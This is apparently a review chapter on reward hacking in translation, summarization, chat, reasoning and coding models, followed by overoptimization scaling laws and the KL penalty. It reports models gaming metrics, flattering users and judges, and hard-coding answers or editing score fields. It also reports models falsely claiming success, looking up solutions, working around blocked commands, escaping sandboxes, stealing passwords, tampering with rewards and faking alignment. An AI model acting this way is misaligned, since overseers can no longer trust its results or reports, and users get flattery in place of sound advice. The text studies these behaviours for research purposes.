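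The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest reward, and this choice affected what they found. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 training steps on English–German but after only 100 on German–English, where the other metrics stayed steady. Early in the English–German run, the model had improved on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE while losing a little on BLEU and BERTScore, but the researchers' rule selected the later, collapsed model. This exposed the flaw, but a developer who followed the same rule would have deployed the model that produced hotel reviews.

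Two changes prevented the collapse on English–German. The first mixed the reward objective with ordinary cross-entropy training on the references. With 40 to 60 percent of the weight on the reward, the learned metrics rose and the other metrics held steady. The second combined BLEURT with another metric. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 percent, and the entropy of the outputs returned to 11.55 bits. The hotel review scores well on BLEURT but very poorly on COMET, so it no longer gets a high reward.

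These results come only from automatic metrics. The study found that metrics built on the same pretrained network tend to rise and fall together. COMET and UniTE share a pretrained network, so a gain on both is weaker confirmation of improvement than a gain on two metrics built on different networks.

### Rewards without a reference

Quality estimation (QE) scores translations without references, so training needs only source-language text. This is most attractive where translated text is scarce. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) improved translation between English, Ukrainian and Czech more with about 10,000 untranslated sentences than with up to 3 million additional sentence pairs from the web.

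But a QE model has no reference to show it what a translation should look like. One of the inputs was a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. These are the scores that a QE model called COMET-QE-DA gave to three outputs from a system that was supposed to translate it into English:

| Output | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A correct English translation | 2.84 |
| The same heading in German | 4.58 |
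| The English heading plus five invented rules about responsible drinking | 5.60 |

Bad translations that score well may be rare at first, but training can multiply them quickly. He and colleagues sampled eight translations of each sentence and trained the model to imitate only the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 percent of samples contain a mistake that always gets the top score. Then $1-0.99^8$, or about 8 percent, of the training examples contain it. If the model learned to make the mistake as often as it appeared in those examples, the share would rise to 47 percent in the next round and 99 percent in the one after. Real updates are more gradual, but the measured errors followed the same pattern, staying low for much of the training and then rising sharply.

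In three of the four settings with training curves, the QE reward kept rising while BLEURT, used as an independent check, declined at some point. The worst case was NLLB-200-1.3B, a multilingual translation model from Meta, in the low-resource languages. The table gives BLEURT scores on the test sets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Direction | Before reward training | QE reward | QE reward with penalties |
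| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

English–Ukrainian improved while the other three directions got much worse, so a developer who tested only that direction would have missed the failure. COMET, which compares translations with references, would not have helped much either, since its average rose from 71.2 to 73.6 in the failed run. On Czech–Ukrainian, it even gave the failed model a higher score than the repaired one (73.8 versus 72.0). When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found that many were in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET and the QE model are similar enough to both miss this error, since both were developed from much the same human ratings.

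BLEURT signaled the problem here, although it had failed badly as a reward for English–German. A metric is a better check on training when it differs from the reward.

To apply the penalties, a program checks whether the ratio of the translation's length to the source's is within an acceptable range, and whether the translation is in the right language. A translation that fails either test gets an infinite penalty, so the model never trains on it. This fixed the low-resource run and made little difference to the language model Llama-2-7B, which had not had the problem. In the same languages and with the same QE model, Llama-2-7B reached a BLEURT score of 69.5 with the penalties and 69.6 without them.

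Professional translators also judged the repaired Llama model's translations better than or as good as those from its starting point in 92.5 percent of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3 percent for Chinese–English. These results come from a high-resource language pair, not from the setting where training had collapsed.

### A model that wrote its own reference

Newer QE models have not solved the problem. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX-24, one of the best in a 2024 comparison, to train LLaMAX3-8B, a language model that translates among about 100 languages. When the MetricX-24 score was the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67 to 92.43 percent.

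A model asked to translate an English sentence into Chinese could get a MetricX score of −3.70 for a padded Chinese translation, −3.59 for a Japanese translation and −0.66 for an English paraphrase, where higher is better. MetricX measures how closely the source and output agree in meaning, and an English paraphrase can match an English source at least as closely as any translation can. According to Liu and colleagues, repeating the source word for word gets a perfect score.

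A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write its translation, add a label meaning "Chinese translation", and write the same translation again. MetricX receives the source and the translation as one text, with the reference, if there is one, at the end. It apparently treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. After training, the small model did this in 100 percent of cases, while larger models never did.

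One of these outputs received a fairly good score of −2.91. The source is a statement about USA Gymnastics and the US Olympic committee, but the Chinese output refers to a "sports association" and a "sports supervisory body" and never mentions gymnastics.

### Combining three signals

The remedy in *Mending the Holes*, called WALAR, adds two checks to the QE score:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language}\\[2pt] r_{\text{QE}}(x,y)+20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|A|}{m+n}$$

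Here $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the source and the translation, and $|A|$ is the number of word pairs that a separate model matches across the two languages. For a ten-word source, a ten-word translation with nine matches has an $F_1$ of 0.9 and gets a bonus of 18 points. Padding it to twenty words without any new matches lowers $F_1$ to 0.6 and the bonus to 12. A six-word translation that covers only six of the source words gets 15. So padding and omission both lower the bonus by several points, often more than they would raise the QE score.

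Models could also exploit the word matching by leaving source words untranslated, because a copied word matches itself perfectly and earns the bonus. The language detector often missed such mixed-language text, so the researchers added another program that finds and masks passages in a different language before the matching.

To see what each signal contributed, the researchers trained the same model with one, two and all three of them. The BLEU scores come from a version that splits words the same way for all languages, and they are averaged over translation into seven widely differing languages. xCOMET is a learned metric that compares the translation with a reference. The researchers gave every output in the wrong language the lowest xCOMET score.

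| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | BLEU | xCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83 | 18.81 | 69.46 |
| QE only | 92.43% | 40 | 3.27 | 0.13 |
| QE and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.71 | 72.95 |
| All three | 4.44% | 65 | 20.87 | 72.43 |
| Reference translations | 0% | 62 | | |

The language check removed the most obvious failure, but the model still wrote too much, and BLEU ended 5 points below where it had started. Adding the word matching corrected the length and raised BLEU above its original level. (The drop to 40 tokens under the QE-only reward does not have to mean that the model left things out, because most of its output was in the wrong language and some languages need fewer tokens than others.)

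xCOMET was slightly higher without the word matching, so it would have favoured the model that wrote too much. The weight of the bonus shows the same conflict. On the development data, raising it from 0 to 20 took BLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 while xCOMET slipped from 73.58 to 72.53. A weight of 25 lowered both, with BLEU falling to 16.66. The researchers settled on 20 because they trusted BLEU more, reasoning that training on a neural metric might inflate other neural metrics. Since the best value lies so close to a much worse one, the weight probably needs tuning again for a different model or QE metric.

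Native speakers also compared the final model's translations with the original's. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the final model in 42 percent of cases and the original in 24 percent. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent. This is good evidence that the combined reward improved translation quality. It doesn't show that the word matching was necessary, because the judges never saw translations from the model trained without it.

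### BLEU as a safeguard

*Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason briefly before translating. When the only reward was a semantic metric, either COMET or its reference-free relative CometKiwi, the reward climbed while BLEU fell rapidly. The model had begun to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source.

They addressed this by adding BLEU to COMET, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and using the sum as the reward. Copied Chinese words match almost nothing in an English reference, so they don't raise BLEU, and a vague paraphrase raises it only a little. With the combined reward, both metrics rose together. BLEU was the faulty target in Google's experiment, but here it helps correct for COMET's faults. It still gives low scores to good translations with unexpected wording, but it also gives low scores to some kinds of nonsense that a neural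 metric scores highly.

This requires a reference for every training sentence, which WALAR's developers lacked. BLEU also penalizes legitimate rewording. Shu and colleagues saw it fall by 8 points without any clear change in quality, while for Ye and colleagues a fall in BLEU was a sign of copying. Telling these cases apart requires reading the translations.

The mixture does not make the final score trustworthy either. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 66.62 on a combination of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, ahead of two far larger models, DeepSeek-V3 (66.23) and DeepSeek-R1 (65.40). But when professional translators compared translations of 100 sentences between Chinese and English, they preferred DeepSeek-V3 in 40.5 percent of cases and the smaller model in 27.5 percent. They also preferred DeepSeek-R1 to the smaller model, by 47 percent to 41. R1's lead among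 the translators could be due to chance, and the automatic scores also cover German, which the translators did not judge. Still, two of the three metrics in the average were part of the training reward, which may well have inflated the smaller model's score.

### Errors that pass every check

Each of these repairs targets a failure that someone had already noticed. The length and language checks catch gross errors, but He and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations, which are fluent but unsupported content, are much harder to detect. If a QE model overrates hallucinations, training will still make them more common, but with no obvious sign of a problem. A study cited in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* found that COMET was insensitive to changes in numbers and names, which the length and language checks would also miss.

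The checks can also fail in the languages that need QE rewards most. Language identification is unreliable for very small languages, so a penalty based on it may fall on correct translations or miss wrong ones. WALAR's training data excluded target languages that MetricX does not support and most of those written without spaces between words. WALAR's gains extended to target languages outside the training data, but human judges examined only two of the 1,414 translation directions evaluated.

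Liu and colleagues used the same program to detect the wrong language during training and to count wrong-language outputs afterwards, so an output that the program mistook for the right language would earn the reward and then count as correct. MetricX also served as both the reward and one of the final metrics, although the evaluation also gave it a reference translation. BLEU and the human judges provide more independent evidence, and they support a real improvement.

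The gymnastics example shows how much error could still go mostly unpenalized. Suppose the model had written that translation once, without the fake reference. The text would be in Chinese and close to the right length, and most of its words would have a counterpart in the source. The word matching might deduct a point or two for the missing names, or nothing if it paired "gymnastics" with "sports".

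## Reward hacking in summaries, chat, reasoning and code

A page of "Mallorca!" is obviously not a translation, and a simple program can catch most output like it. Fluent text that exploits the score is harder to detect because it resembles good work. Both kinds of failure also occur outside translation, usually because of something the reward did not measure.

### Word overlap without readability

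In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles, using ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 is based on shared single words, ROUGE-2 on shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

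| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

Training on the reward alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but human judges found those summaries the least readable of the three models'. The judges gave the highest ratings to the model trained on both objectives, which averaged 7.04 out of 10 for readability and 7.45 for relevance, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). The abstract by Paulus and colleagues attributes both the ROUGE-1 of 41.16 and the good human ratings to "our model", but the ROUGE-1 score came from the model trained on the reward alone and the ratings came from the model trained on both objectives.

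The remedy, as with the BLEURT-trained translation models, was to mix in cross-entropy training, which favours text that is probable as a whole, a property ROUGE does not measure. This lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.29 points. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excluded the reward-only model from its comparison because of its poor readability, even though it had the higher ROUGE-1.

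Stronger models still have this problem. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study that rewarded summaries for word overlap. Highly capable models again raised the score while their summaries became less coherent and less useful. In some of the study's other tests, the models had to find an exploit by chance before training could reinforce it. That wasn't necessary here because the metric rewarded the wrong thing from the start.

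### What human raters overlook

Human ratings can capture readability, but raters take shortcuts, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns the shortcuts too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write summaries. Paid labelers picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. PPO then trained GPT-2 using the reward model's predictions.

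The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries even to human-written reference summaries, though not to the first three sentences of the article. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the company had asked labelers only to ensure accuracy, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. Some labelers may also have looked for copying as a quick way to check a summary.

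The ratings could not reveal the copying, because the final model's evaluators came from the same pool as the people who had trained it. The researchers saw it in the summaries themselves. They had never told labelers to mark copying down, so clearer instructions are the obvious fix. A separate problem was that a reward model trained only on the original model's text led to summaries that were often inaccurate. Collecting new comparisons during training fixed this, and on one dataset labelers preferred the version with new comparisons 71 percent of the time.

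In another experiment, the fault was in the code. The policy's total reward was

$$R=r-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ comes from the reward model and the second term is the KL penalty. A programming error flipped the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, but the same error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and in effect the model maximized $-r$ while still paying for any drift from ordinary English. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only when the run had finished. This was not an exploit, since the model followed the reward it received. But the KL penalty had kept the text fluent without making it acceptable.

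Raters who favour longer answers introduce a less obvious error called length bias. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the longer one $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ higher. When all the rollouts for a prompt are equally good, their rewards then differ only because of length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. The longer answers may look more thorough, so a fair test has to compare answers of similar length.

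### Approval instead of help

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

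Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move. For example, if a reward is 80 percent quality and 20 percent user approval, and training can raise quality by 0.05 but approval by 0.5, then quality adds 0.04 to the total and approval adds 0.10. Most of the gain comes from approval, despite its smaller weight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real weights. The company called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs reward is a likely contributor but has not been proven to be the only cause.

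OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same signals that can reward flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response.

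OpenAI changed its mind after monitoring the release for two days. It altered the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with behavior could block future launches. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, but it is weak evidence of whether the answer was good advice.

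### Goblins

A reward for style can also reinforce unintended habits. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful and wise.

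The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as other responses. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of this. To see whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs that contained them.

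The habit also spread to places where the reward never applied. Goblins and gremlins became more common without the Nerdy prompt by nearly the same relative proportion as with it. OpenAI thinks that reused text strengthened the effect. Rewarded outputs contained creatures, some outputs went into the data for supervised training, and the next model learned the habit by imitation. GPT-5.5's supervised data did contain many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

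A single mention of a goblin is not an error, and OpenAI's investigators found the pattern only by counting mentions. They did this after users complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher suggested adding the two words to the check. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction suppresses the habit but does not remove it from the weights.

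### Judges that accept praise

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that grades each answer, but this model can give high grades to text that no person would accept. The crudest examples are the empty answers that ended several of Li and colleagues' mathematics runs, though these are easy to spot because answer length drops to almost nothing.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an agent's action, such as the text a terminal will display after a command. A judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The predicting model learned to insert praise into its output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both additions raised the score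 without making the prediction more accurate.

The team added a program that checks some predictions exactly. It also had the judge require an exact match wherever the right output is predictable, so that praise there does not raise the score. Finally, it showed the judge only the prediction and withheld the model's reasoning, which could contain more praise. The stricter judging probably helped more than the program. The judge's average score, multiplied by 5, and the program's score, which is 0 or 25, count in a ratio of 9 to 1. If that ratio is a weighting within each example, praise that lifts the judge's average from 3 to 4 adds 4.5 points, while failing the exact check loses only 2.5.

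Another design asked the judge whether an output could have come from a real system. This prevented some flattery but barely trained the model. When a prediction was almost identical to the real output, the judge could only guess, so excellent predictions often lost.

When a model grades itself, the simplest way to exploit the reward is to report falsely. In one of IBM's experiments, models answered questions and then reported whether their answers were right. When audits were rare, they learned to claim success even when their answers were wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 for claiming success, −1 for a false claim that an audit catches, and 0 for admitting a mistake. If audits cover 10 percent of answers, a false claim gets an average reward of 0.8. Audits have to cover at least half of answers before a false claim is no better than admitting the mistake.

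### Shorter answers that stop working

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens on an easy problem, so developers often add a reward for brevity. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested 11 rewards of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per mathematics problem. Their main comparison used

$$r=c+0.3\,c\,(1-\ell/L)-\beta\,(1-c)(1-\ell/L)$$

plus a reward for correct formatting. Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ the maximum length. Right answers earn a bonus for being short, and $\beta$ sets the size of the length penalty on wrong ones. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. The untrained model scored 88.8 percent with 5,553 tokens.

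| Run | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\beta=0$, first seed | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| $\beta=0$, second seed | 87.8% / 2,778 | 67.8% / 970 | 59.6% / 591 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 87.8% / 2,879 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 65.8% / 901 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 88.0% / 3,366 | 62.8% / 832 | 61.8% / 991 |
| $\beta=0.10$ | 86.8% / 3,874 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

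Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at $\beta=0.01$. At step 400, the runs that later collapsed still looked successful. The run with the second seed had halved the length of its answers and lost only one point of accuracy, so it looked better than the run that survived, and stopping there would have produced a useful model.

Lee and colleagues conclude that length penalties on wrong answers cause the collapse. These five runs alone are weak evidence for that, because one of the two runs without a penalty also collapsed. If the penalty made no difference, the only run that didn't collapse would still be one of those two 40 percent of the time. The wider comparison is more convincing. Rewards with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers consistently led to collapse, while rewards that applied this penalty only to right answers, or deducted a fixed amount beyond some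 threshold, were mostly stable.

Such a small penalty could matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, their lengths are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the reward falls in proportion to length. The division cancels the size of the penalty, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 however small it is. Without the penalty, the group would have produced no update. Lee and colleagues call such updates explosive, but the division also limits each advantage to at most $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$ in a group of 16.

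A larger problem is that their explanation assumes the penalty subtracts more from long wrong answers, but the formula they give for these runs subtracts more from short ones. As written, it would encourage longer wrong answers. The bonus for short right answers may therefore have caused much of the damage. The model started out getting most problems right, so many groups probably had 16 right answers, and in those groups length alone determined the advantages. This would also explain why a run without any penalty collapsed.

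Their own remedy rewards brevity only in correct answers, measures it against a running average of their lengths, and reduces the bonus when accuracy falls. It cut token use on MATH-500 by 62 percent, with about the same accuracy as the original model. This kind of collapse, like that of the four-token coding model in Verma's runs, is easy to see in training logs that record both length and accuracy.

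### Code that passes the tests

A program can pass its tests without doing the task. A model may hard-code the expected answers, change the tests, or look up a published solution. In one IBM experiment, models submitted code in a file that also contained a field for the score, and they learned to edit the score.

METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers hacked their rewards on programming and research tasks. The models exploited bugs in the scoring code, even though they could state, when asked, that users would not want this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's test of whether instructions help. On one task, the hacking rate was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent with a request not to cheat, and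 95 percent with a request to use only the intended methods. Two other wordings lowered it to 70 percent. The differences may be chance, since all of these figures are multiples of 5, which suggests few runs, but the rate was at least 70 percent with every wording.

In more recent cases, models often look up the answer instead of working it out. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The reviewing model judged that 63 percent of the successful repairs had retrieved a known solution. Closing a loophole helps, but agents may look for another. When the Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, where many solutions are public, its agents tried other commands.

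Training can strengthen this behavior because a successful cheat earns the same reward as honest work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught OpenAI's o3 different assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then tested it on cases where those preferences conflicted. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification or altering the function that evaluates the result. Reward-based training was associated with higher rates of cheating, but the finished models also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot show that the training was the cause.

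Reward training does not always produce cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a failed first attempt to induce it by training Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models may never have sampled an exploit, in which case limited exploration kept them from learning to cheat. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though their methods of cheating have become more elaborate.

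Developers often read the model's reasoning because passing tests and readable code don't reveal this kind of failure. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 percent of cheating episodes, so searching for such statements would miss more than a quarter of them.

### Does cheating spread beyond graded tasks?

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and test sets, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. A month later, Anthropic published an experiment on how far such behavior can spread. Researchers trained an Opus-class model, the size of Anthropic's large Claude models, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a real training run by a developer that had made little effort to prevent cheating.

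The model learned to cheat in training. In simulations it went much further, breaking out of its restricted environment, stealing passwords and attacking outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack, so the flawed training environments are a very likely cause.

Yet the behavior stayed largely within graded tasks. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, the model did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmark or grader, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and showed it the grader. Its behavior therefore depended mainly on whether a task appeared to be graded, which anyone who writes a prompt can change. Ordinary programming also involves tests, so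 this limit offers the least protection where cheating is most rewarded. It also makes the problem harder to detect, because a routine conversation with the model would not reveal the behavior.

An earlier Anthropic study found a broader effect. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model began to consider harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged a tool for detecting misalignment. The hints and the models' other training may each explain some of the difference between the two studies, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

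John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that models can hack an automatic grading program outright, but can only flatter or nudge a grader that applies a loose set of criteria. This distinction fits many of these cases. Models may treat people more like the second kind of grader, in which case they would misbehave more subtly towards users than on tests. Sycophancy and self-praise are consistent with this idea, but it remains a conjecture.

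### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for current models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1 percent (TechRadar, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The rate was 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). The Gemini figure does not represent Google's newest models, since the same tracker includes two Gemini 4 models in another test.

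The rates come from only 25 scenarios. One scenario in 25 is 4 percent, so Gray Swan must have run each one several times to get a rate of 0.8 percent. Repeated runs make the rate for those scenarios more precise, but they provide little information about other situations. If a model cheats in a tenth of all situations that offer an opportunity, a random sample of 25 has a 7 percent chance of including none in which it cheats. A rate of 4.1 percent could also come almost entirely from one scenario in which the model always cheats. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.8 and 4.1 percent might not appear with a different set of scenarios.

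Gray Swan also points out that low rates add up because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

Developers report progress but also acknowledge limits in their checks. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from pretraining data to how rollouts are graded. In its 2026 review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that an initial scan had missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

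OpenAI's system card for Astra warns that models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated, which limits what such tests can establish. Tests will underestimate cheating in ordinary use if a model behaves better when it recognizes a safety test, but they might overestimate it for a model like the one in Anthropic's experiment, which misbehaved mainly when it could see a grader.

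## Limiting the damage from an imperfect reward

A length check or a stricter judge fixes one known fault in a reward. Other safeguards work even when nobody knows the fault, mostly by limiting how far training can optimize the reward. How strict they need to be depends on how soon a higher reward stops meaning better output.

### How far a proxy can take a model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a model in place of people. They treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They used that model's labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model against each proxy with PPO. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and later fell.

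Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the formulas and depend on the proxy. The second formula is for reranking, also called best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

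With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks where its derivative, $a-b\log d-b$, is zero. That gives $d=e^{a/b-1}=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to texts unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never turns down.

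Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from being trained against the proxy, though its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, and some coding agents now seem able to do this. The gold reward was itself a model, so the experiment leaves out the errors people make when they judge text.

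Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The gain still grows at first with $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues had found. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, increasing it further brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. A hundred times as much data therefore raises this limit by only about 4.6 units. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about a quarter.

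The tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Logarithmic growth fitted far better than growth with $\sqrt M$, but for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The tests reranked and reweighted samples without training a policy. Reinforcement learning typically uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, so the rule is a better guide to how the budget should grow than to its exact size.

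### What the KL penalty does

The usual way to limit drift is the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

In theory, the best policy under this objective is

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

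where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p_\theta\|p^*]$, which is largest when the policy matches $p^*$.

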